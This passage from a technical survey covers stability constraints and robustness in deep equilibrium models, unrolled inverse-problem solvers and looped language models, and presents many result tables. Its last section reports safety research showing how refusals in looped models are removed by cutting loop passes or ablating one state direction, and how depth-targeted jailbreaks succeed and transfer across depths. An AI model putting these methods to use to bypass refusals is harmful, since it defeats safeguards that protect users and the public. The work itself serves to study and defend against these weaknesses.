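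In one ablation, they replaced the equation with an inequality that let W fall faster than required. This made the dynamics more stable, doubling the average pull towards the target, but clean accuracy fell from 90.74% to 89.81%, and accuracy also fell under every type of noise and attack they tried. The attacks were weak, but the drops on clean and noisy images do not depend on them.

### Constraints at the fixed point of a DEQ

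The most common constraint for DEQs is a penalty on the size of the block's Jacobian at the fixed point, where the run ends. Bai, Koltun and Kolter proposed it in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021). If that size is below 1, the block shrinks small differences between states near the fixed point. The penalty takes little compute, but it guarantees nothing about states further away.

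A penalty on the Jacobian at the clean fixed point can be low even when an attacker can make the loop diverge. For example, with the block f(z; x) = z² + x and x = 0, the loop starts at its fixed point, 0. The derivative 2z is also 0 there, so the penalty is as low as it can be. If an attacker raises x to 0.2, the fixed point moves to 0.28. At x = 0.3 there is no fixed point, and the state grows without limit.

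The change happens at x = 0.25, where two fixed points merge at 0.5 and the derivative is exactly 1. Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, calls such a point a fold and observes that no proof based on contraction can hold there. Borisevich's method follows one chosen fixed point as the input changes gradually, even through folds, and returns either a certified result or "inconclusive". The certificate shows that the solver found the intended fixed point to the requested precision, but not that an attacked image would get the same label. Solver correctness and robustness to attack are still linked, because when a DEQ has several fixed points, the input alone does not determine its answer.

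In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, a multiscale DEQ reached 91.86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Jacobian regularisation and 93.23% without it. The regularised network used seven solver steps, and the unregularised one used 18. Using fewer steps made training 2.22 times as fast but may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues used the same penalty to stabilise PGD-AT but did not report how much it contributed to robustness.

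Chu, Wei and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024). Their LyaDEQ treats the DEQ as a dynamical system and enforces stability by projection instead of a penalty. In the general form of this technique, the network learns a Lyapunov function V along with an unconstrained rate of change f, and wherever f breaks the condition, it substitutes

f − ∇V · max(0, ∇V · f + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

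For example, if V = z², α = 1, z = 1 and f = 1, the state is moving away from the target at 0, and the violation is 2 + 1 = 3. The correction changes f to 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −0.5, which satisfies the condition exactly. The same correction applies at every state, so the constraint holds by construction, whether or not training succeeds.

Luo and colleagues object that global stability pulls the features of all classes towards the same point and shrinks the margins between them. Chu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the layers after the stability module orthogonal, which helps keep different fixed points apart. Luo and colleagues tested the projection in a neural ODE, not in LyaDEQ. Clean accuracy was 90.03%, 1.42 points below that of the ordinary neural ODE, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was only 3.31%. The projection also made inference about three and a half times slower.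 It guarantees that a disturbed state returns to the target while the image stays fixed, but an attacked image changes f itself and can move the target.

### Constraints on the whole block

*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* bounds each operation in the block and combines the bounds to limit how far apart one application of the block can push two states. In the standard multiscale DEQ, the combined bound would be useless, mainly because of normalisation. Normalisation divides a group of features by their standard deviation, which can magnify a difference more than 300 times if the features hardly vary.

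The new design subtracts the mean but skips the division. It also caps the convolution weights after every update, scales down the activation function, and replaces sums of a layer's input and output with weighted averages. Changing only the activation's scale lowers the bound on the contraction factor from 14.43 to either 1.0 or 0.03, and only the bound of 0.03 guarantees convergence.

At 0.03, the solver needed two steps and training was 4.75 times as fast as for an ordinary multiscale DEQ. With plain iteration, one application of the block removes at least 97% of the distance to the fixed point, so an intermediate-state loss would have almost no trajectory to constrain. This strict version reached 90.47% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which shows that a DEQ can do well there with hardly any iteration.

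The network loses accuracy largely because of the weighted averages. With the bound at 1.0, it scored 91.44% and its solver took 5.4 steps on average during training. Restoring ordinary sums raised accuracy to 93.35% but increased the steps to 14.5. Restoring standard normalisation raised accuracy to 92.78%, but the solver ran to its 18-step limit every time.

This constraint covers the state but not the image, so it makes k small in the build-up bound L‖δ‖/(1 − k) but does not limit L, the block's sensitivity to the image. With k = 0.03, the loop can amplify the disturbance from a single step by at most about 3%, but that disturbance could be as large as in any ordinary network. Without results under attack, it is unclear whether the faster convergence improves robustness.

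Monotone DEQs, which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020, control the end state without controlling the path. They compute z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and restrict W so that

v · (I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every v, with m above 0

This guarantees a unique fixed point, which an attack of size ε can move by at most ‖U‖ε/m. For example, in the block z = max(0, −3z + x), m is 4, so a shift of 0.1 in x moves the fixed point by at most 0.025. But with x = 1, plain iteration from zero alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches the fixed point at 0.25. A monotone DEQ therefore needs a suitable solver, and its intermediate states can be far from the answer even though the answer is stable.

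Bounds on the fixed point directly give certificates, but these are often weak. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the sensitivity bound certified 83.09% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 and 50.56% at 0.2, while FI-ODE certified 95.75% and 81.65%. A more exact method for monotone DEQs certified 99 of 100 images at 0.1 but was too slow to run on the whole test set.

Another option is to use interval bounds, which track a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the state. They certify an image if the right class scores highest even for the worst combination of values within those limits. The bounds can be too wide because they ignore disturbances that cancel. In the one-number block with a = −0.9, a shift of 0.1 in x moves the fixed point by 0.053, but the interval allows for a shift of 1, about 19 times as much. Training can favour networks whose intervals stay narrow, although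 this restricts the networks further.

Randomised smoothing, which needs no bound on the block, classifies many copies of an image with random noise and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the winning class is sure to get at least 90% of the votes, no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.32 can alter the answer. This works for any DEQ but gives no guarantee about its states, and the solver has to run for every noisy copy. Serialized smoothing (2024) saves time by starting the solver for each copy from a solution already found.

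### What the constraints cost, and what adversarial training adds

The clean accuracies below are for CIFAR-10. Each pair compares a constrained network with the closest unconstrained one from the same experiments.

| Method | Where the constraint holds | Clean accuracy, without and with | Most demanding robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LyaNet, random states | Approximately, across a sampled region | 81.50%, 82.78% | 4.32% under AutoAttack, 16/255 |
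| FI-ODE | On the whole class boundary, for certified images | 69.05%, 78.34% | 42.27% certified, ℓ2 limit 0.141 |
| Exponent penalty | Approximately, from the start to a chosen time | Toy data only | None |
| Zubov-Net | Approximately, on and near clean runs | 91.45%, 91.29% | 6.84% under AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| Projection, as in LyaDEQ | Everywhere | 91.45%, 90.03% | 3.31% under AutoAttack, 16/255 |
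| Jacobian regularisation | Approximately, at the fixed point | 93.23%, 91.86% | None without adversarial training |
| Lipschitz DEQ, bound 0.03 | Everywhere | 93.23%, 90.47% | None |

The AutoAttack result for LyaNet comes from Luo and colleagues' version, which had higher clean accuracy than the original. FI-ODE's baseline already has limited sensitivity, which is why its clean accuracy is so low and why Lyapunov training could improve it.

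Penalties at sampled states reduce clean accuracy little or not at all, while the two constraints that hold everywhere reduce it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The projected network was not robust even though its constraint holds everywhere, because the constraint applied to the state and did not limit the effect of the image. FI-ODE limits both, and it is the only neural ODE in the table with proven robustness.

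Adversarial training made a much larger difference than any of these constraints. When Luo and colleagues trained Zubov-Net with TRADES, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 rose from 6.84% to 25.81%, and its clean accuracy fell from 91.29% to 88.81%. The best conventional adversarially trained network in the same test had 25.13% robust and 87.90% clean accuracy, so the stability method added 0.68 and 0.91 points, respectively. These gains are about as small as those from the intermediate-state loss, and the results table includes no repeated runs to compare them with.

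In that combination, TRADES compared only the final predictions. FI-ODE's control experiments went further and applied an adversary to the stability condition itself. The network had to keep a two-wheeled vehicle balanced even if each of the vehicle's physical constants was wrong by up to 2%. During training, the adversary searched for the states and constants that most violated the condition, and the network learned from those.

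| Training | Stays balanced, normal constants | Stays balanced, worst constants | Proof for all constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LyaNet | 90.2% | 52.6% | No |
| With boundary sampling | 100% | 68.9% | No |
| With adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | No |
| With both | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The constants in this task correspond to the image, since they enter the dynamics at every moment. The result suggests a training method for DEQs that lies between the approaches compared so far. It would attack the image, sample states both on and around the attacked run, and penalise the block wherever the loss doesn't fall fast enough. This training might carry over to a DEQ, whose state has many thousands of entries, but the stability proof would not. Proving stability for all the constants took 55 minutes even though the vehicle's state has only three entries.

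## Step-by-step constraints in unrolled solvers

An unrolled solver reconstructs a signal, such as an image, from incomplete measurements. Each intermediate state is a rough version of that signal, so researchers can measure the state's error without a readout head. A loss on these states constrains them directly, whereas in a classifier it constrains only the predictions that the head makes from the states.

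### From an algorithm to a network

Suppose a scanner records measurements x = Az plus noise, where z is the image and A is a known matrix. With fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the measurements equally well, so a classical algorithm repeats a simple update to search for one that both fits and looks plausible.

In the simplest case, z is a single number, A is 2 and there is no noise. Gradient descent on half the squared mismatch repeats

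z[t+1] = z[t] + 2μ(x − 2z[t])

where μ is the step size. If x = 2, the right answer is 1. With μ = 0.125, the estimates are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. With μ = 0.25, the first step lands on 1. Unrolling fixes the number of steps and learns quantities such as μ from examples, so that a few steps can do the work of many.

The idea goes back to Gregor and LeCun, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) recounts. Their network, LISTA, unrolls an algorithm called ISTA, which looks for a signal whose entries are mostly zero. Each layer computes

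z[t+1] = S( M·z[t] + B·x )

where S moves every entry towards zero by a set amount, stopping at zero, and M and B are learned matrices. The measurements x enter at every layer, which is input injection again. Unlike a DEQ, an unrolled solver often has separate weights for each layer.

Training an unrolled solver gives exact gradients but requires storing every intermediate state, so applications typically use only 5 to 10 steps, according to *i-DEQ* (2026). Exact gradients also remove one of the main difficulties in attacking a deep equilibrium model (DEQ).

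### Progress at every layer

An unrolled solver trained only on its final error does not necessarily behave like the algorithm it is based on. In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) unrolled gradient descent with a learned direction for each step. In their example, the states moved erratically until the last one or two layers brought them close to the solution. When they added noise at the third step, the network finished further from the solution than it had started, while ordinary gradient descent recovered from the same noise.

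Their remedy is to require progress at every layer:

minimise over θ the average of ‖z[T] − z*‖²

subject to: the average of ( ‖z[t] − z*‖ − (1 − c)·‖z[t−1] − z*‖ ) ≤ 0, for every t from 1 to T

Here z* is the right answer and T is the number of layers. With c = 0.05, the average distance to z* must shrink by at least 5% per layer. A second version replaces the distance with the size of the objective's gradient, so it does not require knowing z*. Both resemble LyaNet's condition that the loss keep falling, but they apply only on average, so the distance or gradient may still grow for some inputs.

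To train the network, Hadou and colleagues add the constraints to the loss, each scaled by its own multiplier. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the multipliers. A layer's multiplier rises while the layer violates its constraint and falls, though never below zero, once the layer satisfies it. The constraints that are hardest to satisfy therefore get the most weight, and nobody has to set the multipliers by hand. Hadou and colleagues also add random noise before each layer during training, so that the layer learns to make progress from states that the previous layers would not have produced.

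They prove a convergence result for the gradient version. Suppose each layer satisfies its constraint to within a margin ζ with probability 1 − p, and the gradient never exceeds M. As the number of layers grows, the smallest gradient reached so far has an average size of at most

(1/c)·( ζ + pM/(1 − p) )

With c = 0.05, the factor 1/c is 20. Because the gradient cannot exceed M, the bound is informative only if p is below about 4.8%. The bound also applies to the best state in a very long network, whereas the test networks had five or ten layers. Over ten layers, the distance constraints alone guarantee only a 40% reduction, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, so any further reduction has to come from the loss on the final state.

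In a ten-layer LISTA for greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the constraints changed the intermediate estimates but had little effect on the final one. The target for each image was the result of 10,000 steps of ISTA, and both the constrained and the ordinary network ended almost exactly at the target. The ordinary network stayed at nearly the same distance from it through the intermediate layers, while the constrained one approached it gradually. When Hadou and colleagues left the first layer unconstrained, that layer moved the estimate away from the target.

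They then added random noise to the input. The ordinary network had a larger error than the constrained one at every noise level, and the difference grew with the noise. The constraints are the likely cause of the improvement, because training an ordinary LISTA with noise before each layer but no constraints barely helped. Hadou and colleagues recomputed the target for every noisy input, so the test shows that the network still solves the problem it is given, but not that its answer stays the same.

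In a second test, a five-layer network filled in the missing centres of face photographs, and its output was compared with the original images. The reconstructions deteriorated more slowly under noise when the network had been trained with the constraints. Neither test used adversarial perturbations. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to problems whose solutions must themselves satisfy constraints, and reports better performance when the problems differ in size or difficulty from those in training.

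### A loss at every step

A simpler option is a loss that adds up the errors of all the states. In *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this with the usual loss on the last state. They unrolled four algorithms for 5, 15 or 30 steps, with 10% to 40% as many measurements as pixels. The loss over all steps did better in all 48 comparisons.

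The table gives results at 40% for two of the algorithms. DeMUN, the paper's design, uses the gradients from all earlier steps in each update. Projected gradient descent is the solver here, not the attack. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error.

| Algorithm and loss | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
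| DeMUN, last step only | 31.70 | 30.20 | 31.31 |
| DeMUN, all steps equally | 31.87 | 33.68 | 34.05 |
| Projected gradient descent, last step only | 30.85 | 30.53 | 30.33 |
| Projected gradient descent, all steps equally | 31.33 | 32.52 | 32.33 |

Extra steps did not help when the loss applied only to the last step. In the 30-step DeMUN trained this way, the estimates through step 20 were only slightly better than the first. With a loss at every step, the quality of the estimates rose over the steps and then levelled off.

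Chen and colleagues also varied the weights on the steps' losses, using a version of DeMUN in which each step adds a correction to the current estimate. With 30 steps, equal weights gave 34.86 dB, even though the last step had only one-thirtieth of the total weight. The result fell to 34.55 dB when the last step had a quarter of the weight, 33.74 dB when it had half, and 32.89 dB when it had all of it. Penalising only every fifth step gave 34.72 dB, almost as good as penalising them all.

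Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a five-step network, penalising every fifth step is the same as penalising only the last, yet networks trained with these two settings differed by up to 0.41 dB. DeMUN's gain of 0.17 dB with five steps could therefore be noise, but its gains of 2 or 3 dB with more steps are much too large to be noise.

None of these losses is adversarial, so the gains are in ordinary reconstruction quality. They may also be partly due to something specific to unrolled networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that losses at every step provide more gradient information. In their 30-step networks, the gradient of a loss at the end passes back through 210 convolutional layers to reach the start. In a DEQ trained with the phantom gradient, the gradient passes through only a few applications of the block wherever the loss is, so a loss on earlier states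 would not shorten its path.

### Attacks that move the solution

Steady progress towards the solution does not help if an attack has moved the solution. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked and colleagues, 2025) attacks classical algorithms that have no learned parts. These algorithms minimize an objective that depends on the measurements, so when an attacker alters the measurements, they correctly minimize a different objective.

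For example, if x = 0.1z, the solution is z = 10x, so shifting x by 0.1 moves the solution by 1, whichever algorithm finds it. For a plain least-squares problem, the largest possible shift in the solution is the size of the attack divided by the smallest singular value of A, which measures how much the measurements respond to the signal change that affects them least.

Sofer and colleagues ran ISTA to convergence on signals with 1,500 entries, five of them non-zero, using 256 measurements. Changing each measurement by at most 0.025, about 2% of its typical size, produced a substantially different answer. They found similar weaknesses in algorithms that separate face images into components and in algorithms that direct wireless signals. In the wireless test, ordinary jamming would have needed over 50% more noise power to do as much damage as one of their attacks.

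Unrolling can make a solver more or less sensitive to attacks. A five-layer LISTA with ordinary training was more sensitive than classical ISTA, but adversarial training made LISTA less sensitive than either. This training increased the error on clean inputs by about a tenth of the error that the attacks caused. ISTA ran for many more steps, which gives a disturbance more time to build up, so it is fairer to compare the two versions of LISTA with each other. Unrolled ADMM was more robust than the original algorithm even with ordinary training. Adversarial training made it more robust still, again with some loss of quality on clean inputs.

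The adversarial training was output-only, yet it seems to have affected the earlier steps too. Sofer and colleagues proved that the gap between the clean and attacked outputs is at most

‖δ‖ · Σ_t ‖B_t‖ · ‖M_{t+1}‖ · … · ‖M_{T−1}‖

where layer t uses the matrices M_t and B_t, numbered from 0, and B_t includes the step size. This is the build-up bound from earlier, with a separate contraction factor for each layer. Adversarial training lowered the bound compared with ordinary LISTA, although no term in the loss mentioned it. A loss on the last state can therefore reduce the worst-case build-up along the run, at least in a network with five layers.

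Multiplying the norms of separate layers gives a stability bound that ignores any cancellation between them. *Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm* (Chouzenoux, Della Valle and Pesquet, 2024) derives a tighter bound for changes to the measurements, which enter at every layer. For two layers with linear parts U₁ and U₂, the underlying formula averages ‖U₂U₁‖ and ‖U₂‖·‖U₁‖, so it includes half of any reduction from cancellation. Such a bound guarantees a limit on the map's sensitivity without requiring a loss on the states.

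A further worry is that an adversarially trained solver might resist attacks on its training examples but not on new ones. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, proved that for one unrolled version of ADMM the difference between its attacked error on training and test data grows at most like

√( N·T·log(1 + ε) / s )

where T is the number of layers, ε the size of the attack and s the number of training examples. N is the size of a learned transform that all the layers share. Earlier bounds multiplied a factor for each layer. If that factor is 2, going from 5 to 10 layers raises the earlier bound 32-fold but Kouni's by only 41%. Sensitivity to the weights can still grow exponentially with depth, but only its logarithm enters this bound.

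The proof covers a single-step attack, and experiments with ten-step PGD followed the same pattern. A larger N loosens the bound but lowered both clean and attacked error in the experiments, so the bound does not predict the error itself. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network trained and tested with attacks of size 0.1 had a squared error of 0.023 on clean inputs and 0.025 under attack. A network with a more restricted transform had errors of 0.027 and 0.047, respectively.

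Adversarial training also has some support as a reconstruction method in its own right. *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) shows that adversarial training is a convergent regularisation method, meaning that with suitable settings its answers approach the exact solution as measurement noise disappears.

### Smoothing inside each step

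The randomised smoothing described earlier treats the whole network as a single unit. For reconstruction, it averages the outputs rather than counting votes. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, instead smooth every step. Their main network, MoDL, reuses one learned denoiser D throughout. Each step of the smoothed version has two parts:

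1. Add random noise η to the current image several times, denoise each copy, and average the results to get r.
2. Choose the next image z to minimise ‖Az − x‖² + λ‖z − r‖², which keeps it close to both the measurements and r.

They first train the denoiser alone to remove noise from true images, and then train the whole network with

Σ_t E_η ‖D(z[t] + η) − D(s)‖² + λ′‖z[T] − s‖²

where s is the true image and the sum runs over the inputs to all the steps. The first term is a loss on every intermediate state, but with random noise in place of an attacker. A denoiser that gave the same output for every image would reduce it to zero, which the second term prevents.

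Training the denoiser to match s made the network less robust than training it to match D(s). Using D(z[t]), the denoiser's output without the added noise, as the target came close to the best result. Consistency under noise therefore seems to matter more than correcting each early image, much as TRADES penalises changed predictions rather than wrong ones.

Liang and colleagues also applied the method to E2E-VarNet, a 12-step network for MRI. The table gives average scores in decibels over 64 test images. The weighted version learns how much weight to give each denoised copy in the average.

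| Smoothing | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.83 | 30.15 | 23.78 |
| Whole network | 32.58 | 30.67 | 24.56 |
| Every step (SMUG) | 32.64 | 31.24 | 27.85 |
| Every step, weighted | 32.78 | 31.43 | 28.26 |

Smoothing the whole network gained 0.78 dB under attack, while SMUG gained 4.07 dB, or about 60% less squared error. Both lost little on clean scans. SMUG also has its own training loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from where the noise is added. Random noise at test time can weaken PGD unless the attacker averages gradients over many draws, so a stronger attack might reduce the advantage.

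On brain scans with MoDL, SMUG was about as robust as adversarial training and lost much less quality on clean data. It was also substantially more robust than a DEQ. Liang and colleagues then tested networks trained with 8 steps at step counts from 1 to 16. Ordinary MoDL deteriorated at 16 steps even without an attack. SMUG's quality stayed stable, and its scores under attack remained close to its clean scores.

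Their theorem does not explain the result, though. It is another version of the build-up bound, in which the contraction factor is replaced by

q = 0.8·αR/σ

where R is the largest possible size of the denoiser's output, σ is the noise level, and α is 1 when there are fewer measurements than pixels. With σ = 0.01, the level they used for smoothing the whole network, q is below 1 only if R is below 0.0125. R is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values, so real scans far exceed this. At realistic noise levels, the evidence for stability comes from the experiments.

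### What carries over to classifiers

A classifier has a correct label but no correct state, so neither Hadou and colleagues' distance constraint nor Chen and colleagues' loss on the error of each state applies directly to a DEQ. The gradient constraint has a closer equivalent, which is to require the residual ‖f(z; x) − z‖ to shrink at every step. This could help DEQs that stop far from a fixed point and would make their gradients more trustworthy. But it would not make them robust by itself, because an attack can still move the fixed point.

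SMUG's consistency loss is easier to adapt because it doesn't need a correct state. For a DEQ, it would penalise

‖f(z[t] + η; x) − f(z[t]; x)‖²

at each step. For small random η, the average of this penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the block's Jacobian. The adapted loss would therefore be close to the Jacobian penalty that DEQs already use, but applied along the whole run instead of only at the fixed point. It would also cover directions of the state that the readout head ignores.

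Measuring error on the state can also miss differences inside an unrolled solver. In the face experiment, the constrained and unconstrained networks produced almost identical images at every layer. An internal code for those images shrank steadily in the constrained network, as the constraint required, but fluctuated in the unconstrained one. The difference showed in the images only when noise was added to the input.

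Robustness also means something different in classification than in reconstruction. Any change in the final state of a reconstruction counts as error to some degree, and different measurements can legitimately call for a different image. For a classifier, only changes that alter the label matter, so lowering the average error under attack, as SMUG does, need not mean that more images keep their correct label.

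Sofer and colleagues trained against attacks with a loss on the final output, while Chen and colleagues applied a loss to every state but didn't use attacks. Training a small LISTA with both attacks and a loss on every state would test adversarial intermediate-state losses with little compute. The gradients would be exact, and the experimenter could directly measure each state's error under attack. A comparison with output-only adversarial training would show whether the extra losses reduce the build-up of disturbances or only improve the early answers.

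## Safety losses at every depth of looped language models

A looped language model can generate text from any of its intermediate states, so it may be safe at one depth and unsafe at another. Researchers have trained such models with ordinary losses at every pass through the shared layers. In 2026, two groups tried safety losses at several depths.

### A model that can answer after any pass

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a looped model, the readout head can turn the state after any pass through the shared layers into a probability for every possible token. Reading every token from the second pass, for example, produces a complete response at depth 2. A model with four passes can therefore give four different responses to the same prompt.

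Much of this research uses Ouro, a family of models released by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro models have either 1.4 or 2.6 billion weights (1.4B and 2.6B) and make four passes. They have no input injection, so the prompt enters only once, as the starting state, and each pass computes z[t+1] = f(z[t]).

This weakens the build-up argument for penalising early states. An altered prompt changes the starting state but adds no new disturbance at later steps, so only the disturbance carried over from the start remains. Making the block a contraction is not an option either, because without input injection a contracting loop approaches the same state for every prompt.

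In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found that loops that only carry a state, such as Ouro, produced broken or unrelated text when given random noise four times the size of the starting state. Loops that re-read the prompt at every pass were largely unaffected by noise fifty times the size of the starting state. These loops start from a random state anyway, so this result does not show that they resist altered prompts.

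Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with a loss at every pass. After each pass, a small exit gate estimates whether the model should stop, and the resulting probabilities weight the losses:

Σ_t p_t · ℓ_t − β · H(p)

Here ℓ_t is the next-token loss at pass t, p_t is the probability of stopping there, and H(p) is the entropy of the four stopping probabilities. If the gate gives a 50% chance of stopping whenever it has a choice, the weights p_t are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy term keeps the weights spread out. Without it, the gate would give later passes more weight because their losses are usually lower. The extra training would lower those losses further, and the gate would shift still more weight to them, until only the last pass counted, as in output-only training.

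### What ordinary losses do to the passes

Le and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the weight on an early loss. It used a version of Gemma, Google's open language model, that runs a nine-layer block twice. The loss at the second pass always had a weight of 1.

| Weight on first loss | Accuracy after pass 1 | Accuracy after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
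| 0.10 | 47.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the early answers by almost four points without hurting the final ones. Weights above 0.05 improved the early answers further and may have slightly hurt the final ones, though differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

Training the earlier passes can also improve the final answer. In RLTT, a reinforcement-learning method covered in the survey, Ouro writes a solution from its last pass, and the reward for that solution trains the predictions at every pass. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per solution, the 2.6B reasoning model reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 71.6% when the reward trained only the last pass. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the scores were 89.8% and 80.8%.

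Popescu and colleagues showed that the weights also determine how early the right answer appears. They trained small models with six passes on arithmetic problems. One set of fixed weights emphasised the early passes (0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17). Models trained with these weights reached 99% accuracy after an average of about 1.5 passes when they stopped on each problem as soon as they were confident enough. Models trained with equal weights needed 2.7 passes to reach 98%. Other models used a gate that learned the weights during training, with a penalty that drew them towards the same early-weighted pattern. The better of two gate designs needed 2.8 passes to reach 95%.

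These experiments measure predictions, and a loss at several passes does not necessarily make the states settle. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* illustrates this with a puzzle-solving model trained with deep supervision, which computes a loss on the right answer after every few passes and then treats the state as a constant, so gradients from later losses stop there. Yang and colleagues' loss for DEQs cuts off gradients in much the same way.

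But the paper attributes the model's stability to its architecture. Between passes, the model multiplies the state by a learned factor α, which starts small, and adds the input back in. If one pass through the layers can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most 3, then with α = 0.2 the whole step reduces that distance to at most 0.6 times its previous value. Training does not guarantee that α will be small enough, so damping suppresses any remaining oscillation. A variant with the normalisation layers in a different place stopped improving on hard sudokus after about half as much computation.

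Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*. They fine-tuned Ouro on mathematics problems with a loss at either the last pass or every pass, and varied the number of passes between 2 and 16. Their own method freezes the model and trains small modules that control the size and direction of each state update, with a loss only on the final prediction. The table shows the 1.4B model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

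| Training | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 35.8% | 16.7% |
| Loss at the last pass | 44.1% | 38.5% | 30.0% |
| Loss at every pass | 42.7% | 37.1% | 29.0% |
| Controlled updates | 43.4% | 43.5% | 43.4% |

The loss at every pass was no better than ordinary fine-tuning at preventing the decline. On a reading-comprehension test after 16 passes, the model trained with this loss scored 62.3, compared with 54.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 68.3 for controlled updates. Beyond 16 passes, both fine-tuned versions lost about three quarters of their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

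Results from the Ouro models also support this. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if its last state updates were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By this measure, 93–96% of tokens settled in the 2.6B model but only 10–19% in the 1.4B model, although both were trained with losses at every pass.

### Safety changes with depth

Zhu and colleagues reported that Ouro gives fewer harmful answers when it makes more passes, even beyond the four used in training. Conversely, saving computation by making fewer passes can make a model less safe. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) cut the 1.4B reasoning model from four passes to two. It kept 89% of its accuracy on GSM8K, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

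The early states already contained the information needed to refuse, even though the predictions read from them could be unsafe. A simple classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one pass as after four, scoring 0.967 and 0.986 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The missing step was turning recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. When Azizi and colleagues removed a single direction from the 1.4B model's state at full depth, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13%.

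These tests used plain harmful requests. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) also used jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get around a model's refusals. They applied three published attack methods to four sets of harmful requests, targeting each depth separately, and tested every attack at every depth. This gave 192 combinations for each model size. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced an answer a classifier judged harmful.

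| Original model and prompts | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, plain requests | 25.88% | 39.26% | 26.92% | 24.44% |
| 1.4B, jailbreaks | 29.91% | 48.94% | 61.79% | 61.10% |
| 2.6B, plain requests | 41.07% | 21.72% | 29.64% | 28.32% |
| 2.6B, jailbreaks | 48.09% | 70.18% | 72.89% | 71.47% |

Both models were safer at depth 4 than at depth 1 on plain requests, but much less safe under jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' low success rates at depth 1 may partly reflect incoherent answers, which are of little use to an attacker. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, only 98 of the 1.4B reasoning model's 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent after one pass.

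Attacks made for one depth often worked at others. On the 1.4B model, the three attack methods succeeded 49.6% to 74.1% of the time at the depth they targeted and 41.7% to 54.6% of the time elsewhere. By contrast, attacks on one exit of a multi-exit image classifier mostly failed at distant exits. The targeted depth was not always the most vulnerable. In a fine-tuned 2.6B model, attacks made for depth 2 succeeded 66.24% of the time at depth 3, compared with 63.18% for attacks made for depth 3.

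### Averaging a preference loss over the depths

Wang and colleagues first trained both Ouro models on examples of safe responses, with a loss only at depth 4. They then used several forms of preference training on 73,907 pairs of responses from a public dataset. The pairs were fixed in advance and they generated no attacks during training, so the results are evidence about losses at every depth, not about adversarial training.

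Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better response in each pair. At depth d, its loss is

−log σ( β · [ r_d(chosen) − r_d(rejected) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For each response, r_d is the log-probability that the model gives it at depth d, minus the log-probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. Ordinary DPO applies this loss at depth 4. LoopDPO, the extension that Wang and colleagues tested, averages it over all four depths. The table gives the success rates of jailbreaks, including those for SafeBridge, their own method.

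| Model and training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, examples only | 20.52% | 3.27% | 28.80% | 42.49% | 23.77% |
| 1.4B, DPO | 19.18% | 2.72% | 26.89% | 35.44% | 21.06% |
| 1.4B, LoopDPO | 19.75% | 3.24% | 25.99% | 38.59% | 21.89% |
| 1.4B, SafeBridge | 12.07% | 0.98% | 1.05% | 4.16% | 4.56% |
| 2.6B, examples only | 34.50% | 42.51% | 62.91% | 43.69% | 45.90% |
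| 2.6B, DPO | 33.52% | 47.01% | 61.60% | 37.58% | 44.93% |
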